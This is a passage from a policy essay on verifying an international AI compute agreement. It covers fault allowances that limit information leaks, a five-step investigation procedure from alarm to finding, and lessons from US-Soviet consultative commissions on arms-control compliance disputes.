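The Verifier could also use false alarms to leak the Prover's secrets, as in the earlier example of weekly reports. If the environment reported every failed check separately, 40 faults among 4 million checks could carry about 718 bits, enough for two 256-bit secret keys.

The environment should therefore finish its repeats before it releases its one weekly result. The parties also need a fixed allowance for the faults that remain. Less can leak under a low allowance, but an honest Prover will exceed it more often. The following table assumes that four faults a year survive a repeat on average and that no more than one occurs in any week.

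| Faults allowed per year | Chance that honest operation exceeds the allowance | Most information the faults could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 10 bits |
| 4 | 37% | 18 bits |
| 8 | 2% | 30 bits |
| 12 | 0.03% | 38 bits |

An allowance of eight looks reasonable here. Thirty bits is far too little to leak a key, but it is enough to answer 30 yes-or-no questions about a military project. When a repeat or an error log has already explained a fault, the parties can reduce the leak further by reporting it only in a quarterly total. Eight faults reported this way could leak only about 9 bits.

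The two sides have different reasons to count faults, so they need separate counts. The Prover should count every fault that the Verifier hears about, because even one with an innocent explanation can carry a signal. The Verifier should count only unexplained faults, because those might hide cheating.

If disagreements exceed the allowance, the parties should first replace equipment. When one side's cluster repeatedly disagrees with the other two, the parties can take it out of service, destroy its memory and examine the rest of its hardware, along with spares from the same delivery. They can wait to make an accusation until they know whether somebody tampered with the cluster.

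### From an alarm to a finding

Cankaya's overview leaves the details of an investigation open, but says the parties must agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more at each step and ends by identifying either an error or malice. It might have five steps:

1. Repeat the check within a day. Each side's computers run it again inside the evaluation environment.
2. Reveal more of the record within three days. The Prover adds error logs, batch sizes and the traffic just before and after the failed record. All of this stays inside the environment, and the Verifier learns only whether it explains the failure.
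3. Examine the equipment together within a week. Experts from both countries inspect the tap and the computers, and run a harmless job on the suspect chip.
4. Visit the site within two weeks. Inspectors count chips, trace cables and check seals along an agreed route.
5. Issue a finding within 30 days. A joint technical group, perhaps with a mediator to settle narrow questions of fact, writes "fault", "violation" or "unexplained" and gives its reasons.

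At the assumed rates, about 40 alarms a year would reach the first step and four the second. If the prover is complying, few alarms should lead to a site visit.

Thirty days is short enough for a secret training run on 10,000 chips, which would complete about a tenth of its work in that time. It is too long if the Prover uses the whole fleet, which could finish the run in two weeks. But nearly every check would then fail, so the parties can agree to go straight to a site visit after four failures in one day. With 11,000 checks a day and independent faults, four would fail by chance on the same day about once in 500 years. A faulty software update could cause hundreds of failures at once, so the Prover should get a few hours before the visit to show that an update caused them.

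A Verifier might also set off alarms to get its inspectors into a building during a crisis. The agreement can limit the number of visits per year and let the Prover postpone a visit by two days, as long as the suspect machines stay sealed and under guard.

Some investigations will not find the cause of an alarm. An "unexplained" finding should count against the yearly allowance and lead to more frequent checks at that site. It should not count as a violation, because one undiagnosed hardware fault could then end the agreement. But it needs some consequence, or a cheater could get away with violations by making them hard to diagnose.

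The two governments also need a regular forum for discussing these findings. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a body with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Its work would include consultation and review after an incident. The format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The body could oversee the five steps if the countries added verification to its duties.

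### How the consultative commissions handled doubtful cases

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first agreements on strategic weapons. It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

In 1973 American satellites spotted new silos of an unusual design in Soviet missile fields. New missile silos would have broken the agreement, but Soviet officials said these were for launch-control equipment. The Americans kept watching as construction continued, and they closed the matter in 1977 because the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

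The Soviet side complained in turn that shelters over American missile silos hid construction work from satellites. American officials said the shelters kept out the weather, but eventually reduced their size by about half. In 1976, Soviet officials themselves reported that they were behind schedule in dismantling old launchers, and they caught up within months.

The commission settled these cases without ruling that anyone had cheated, so a state could change what it was doing without publicly admitting a violation, or wait for better evidence to clear it. An AI agreement could encourage the same behaviour by treating a fault that the Prover reports first more leniently than one the Verifier discovers. It would have to work faster than the commission did, because the silo question took about four years to settle and a forbidden training run could be over in months.

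Private talks did not help when a state was determined to deny a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials told the commission that the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989.

A later dispute helped end the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but for years it disclosed little about its evidence, partly to protect its sources. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's launch canister on display and invited foreign officials. The United States stayed away because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it. That August, the United States left the treaty.

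The AI monitoring records would avoid part of this problem, but only for declared chips. Both sides would hold the hash of a disputed record, so the Verifier could point to it without exposing a spy, and they would already have agreed on a check that can settle the question. If the Verifier suspected a secret data centre, its evidence would probably come from intelligence it did not want to show, and the joint technical group would be in much the same position as the missile treaty's commission.
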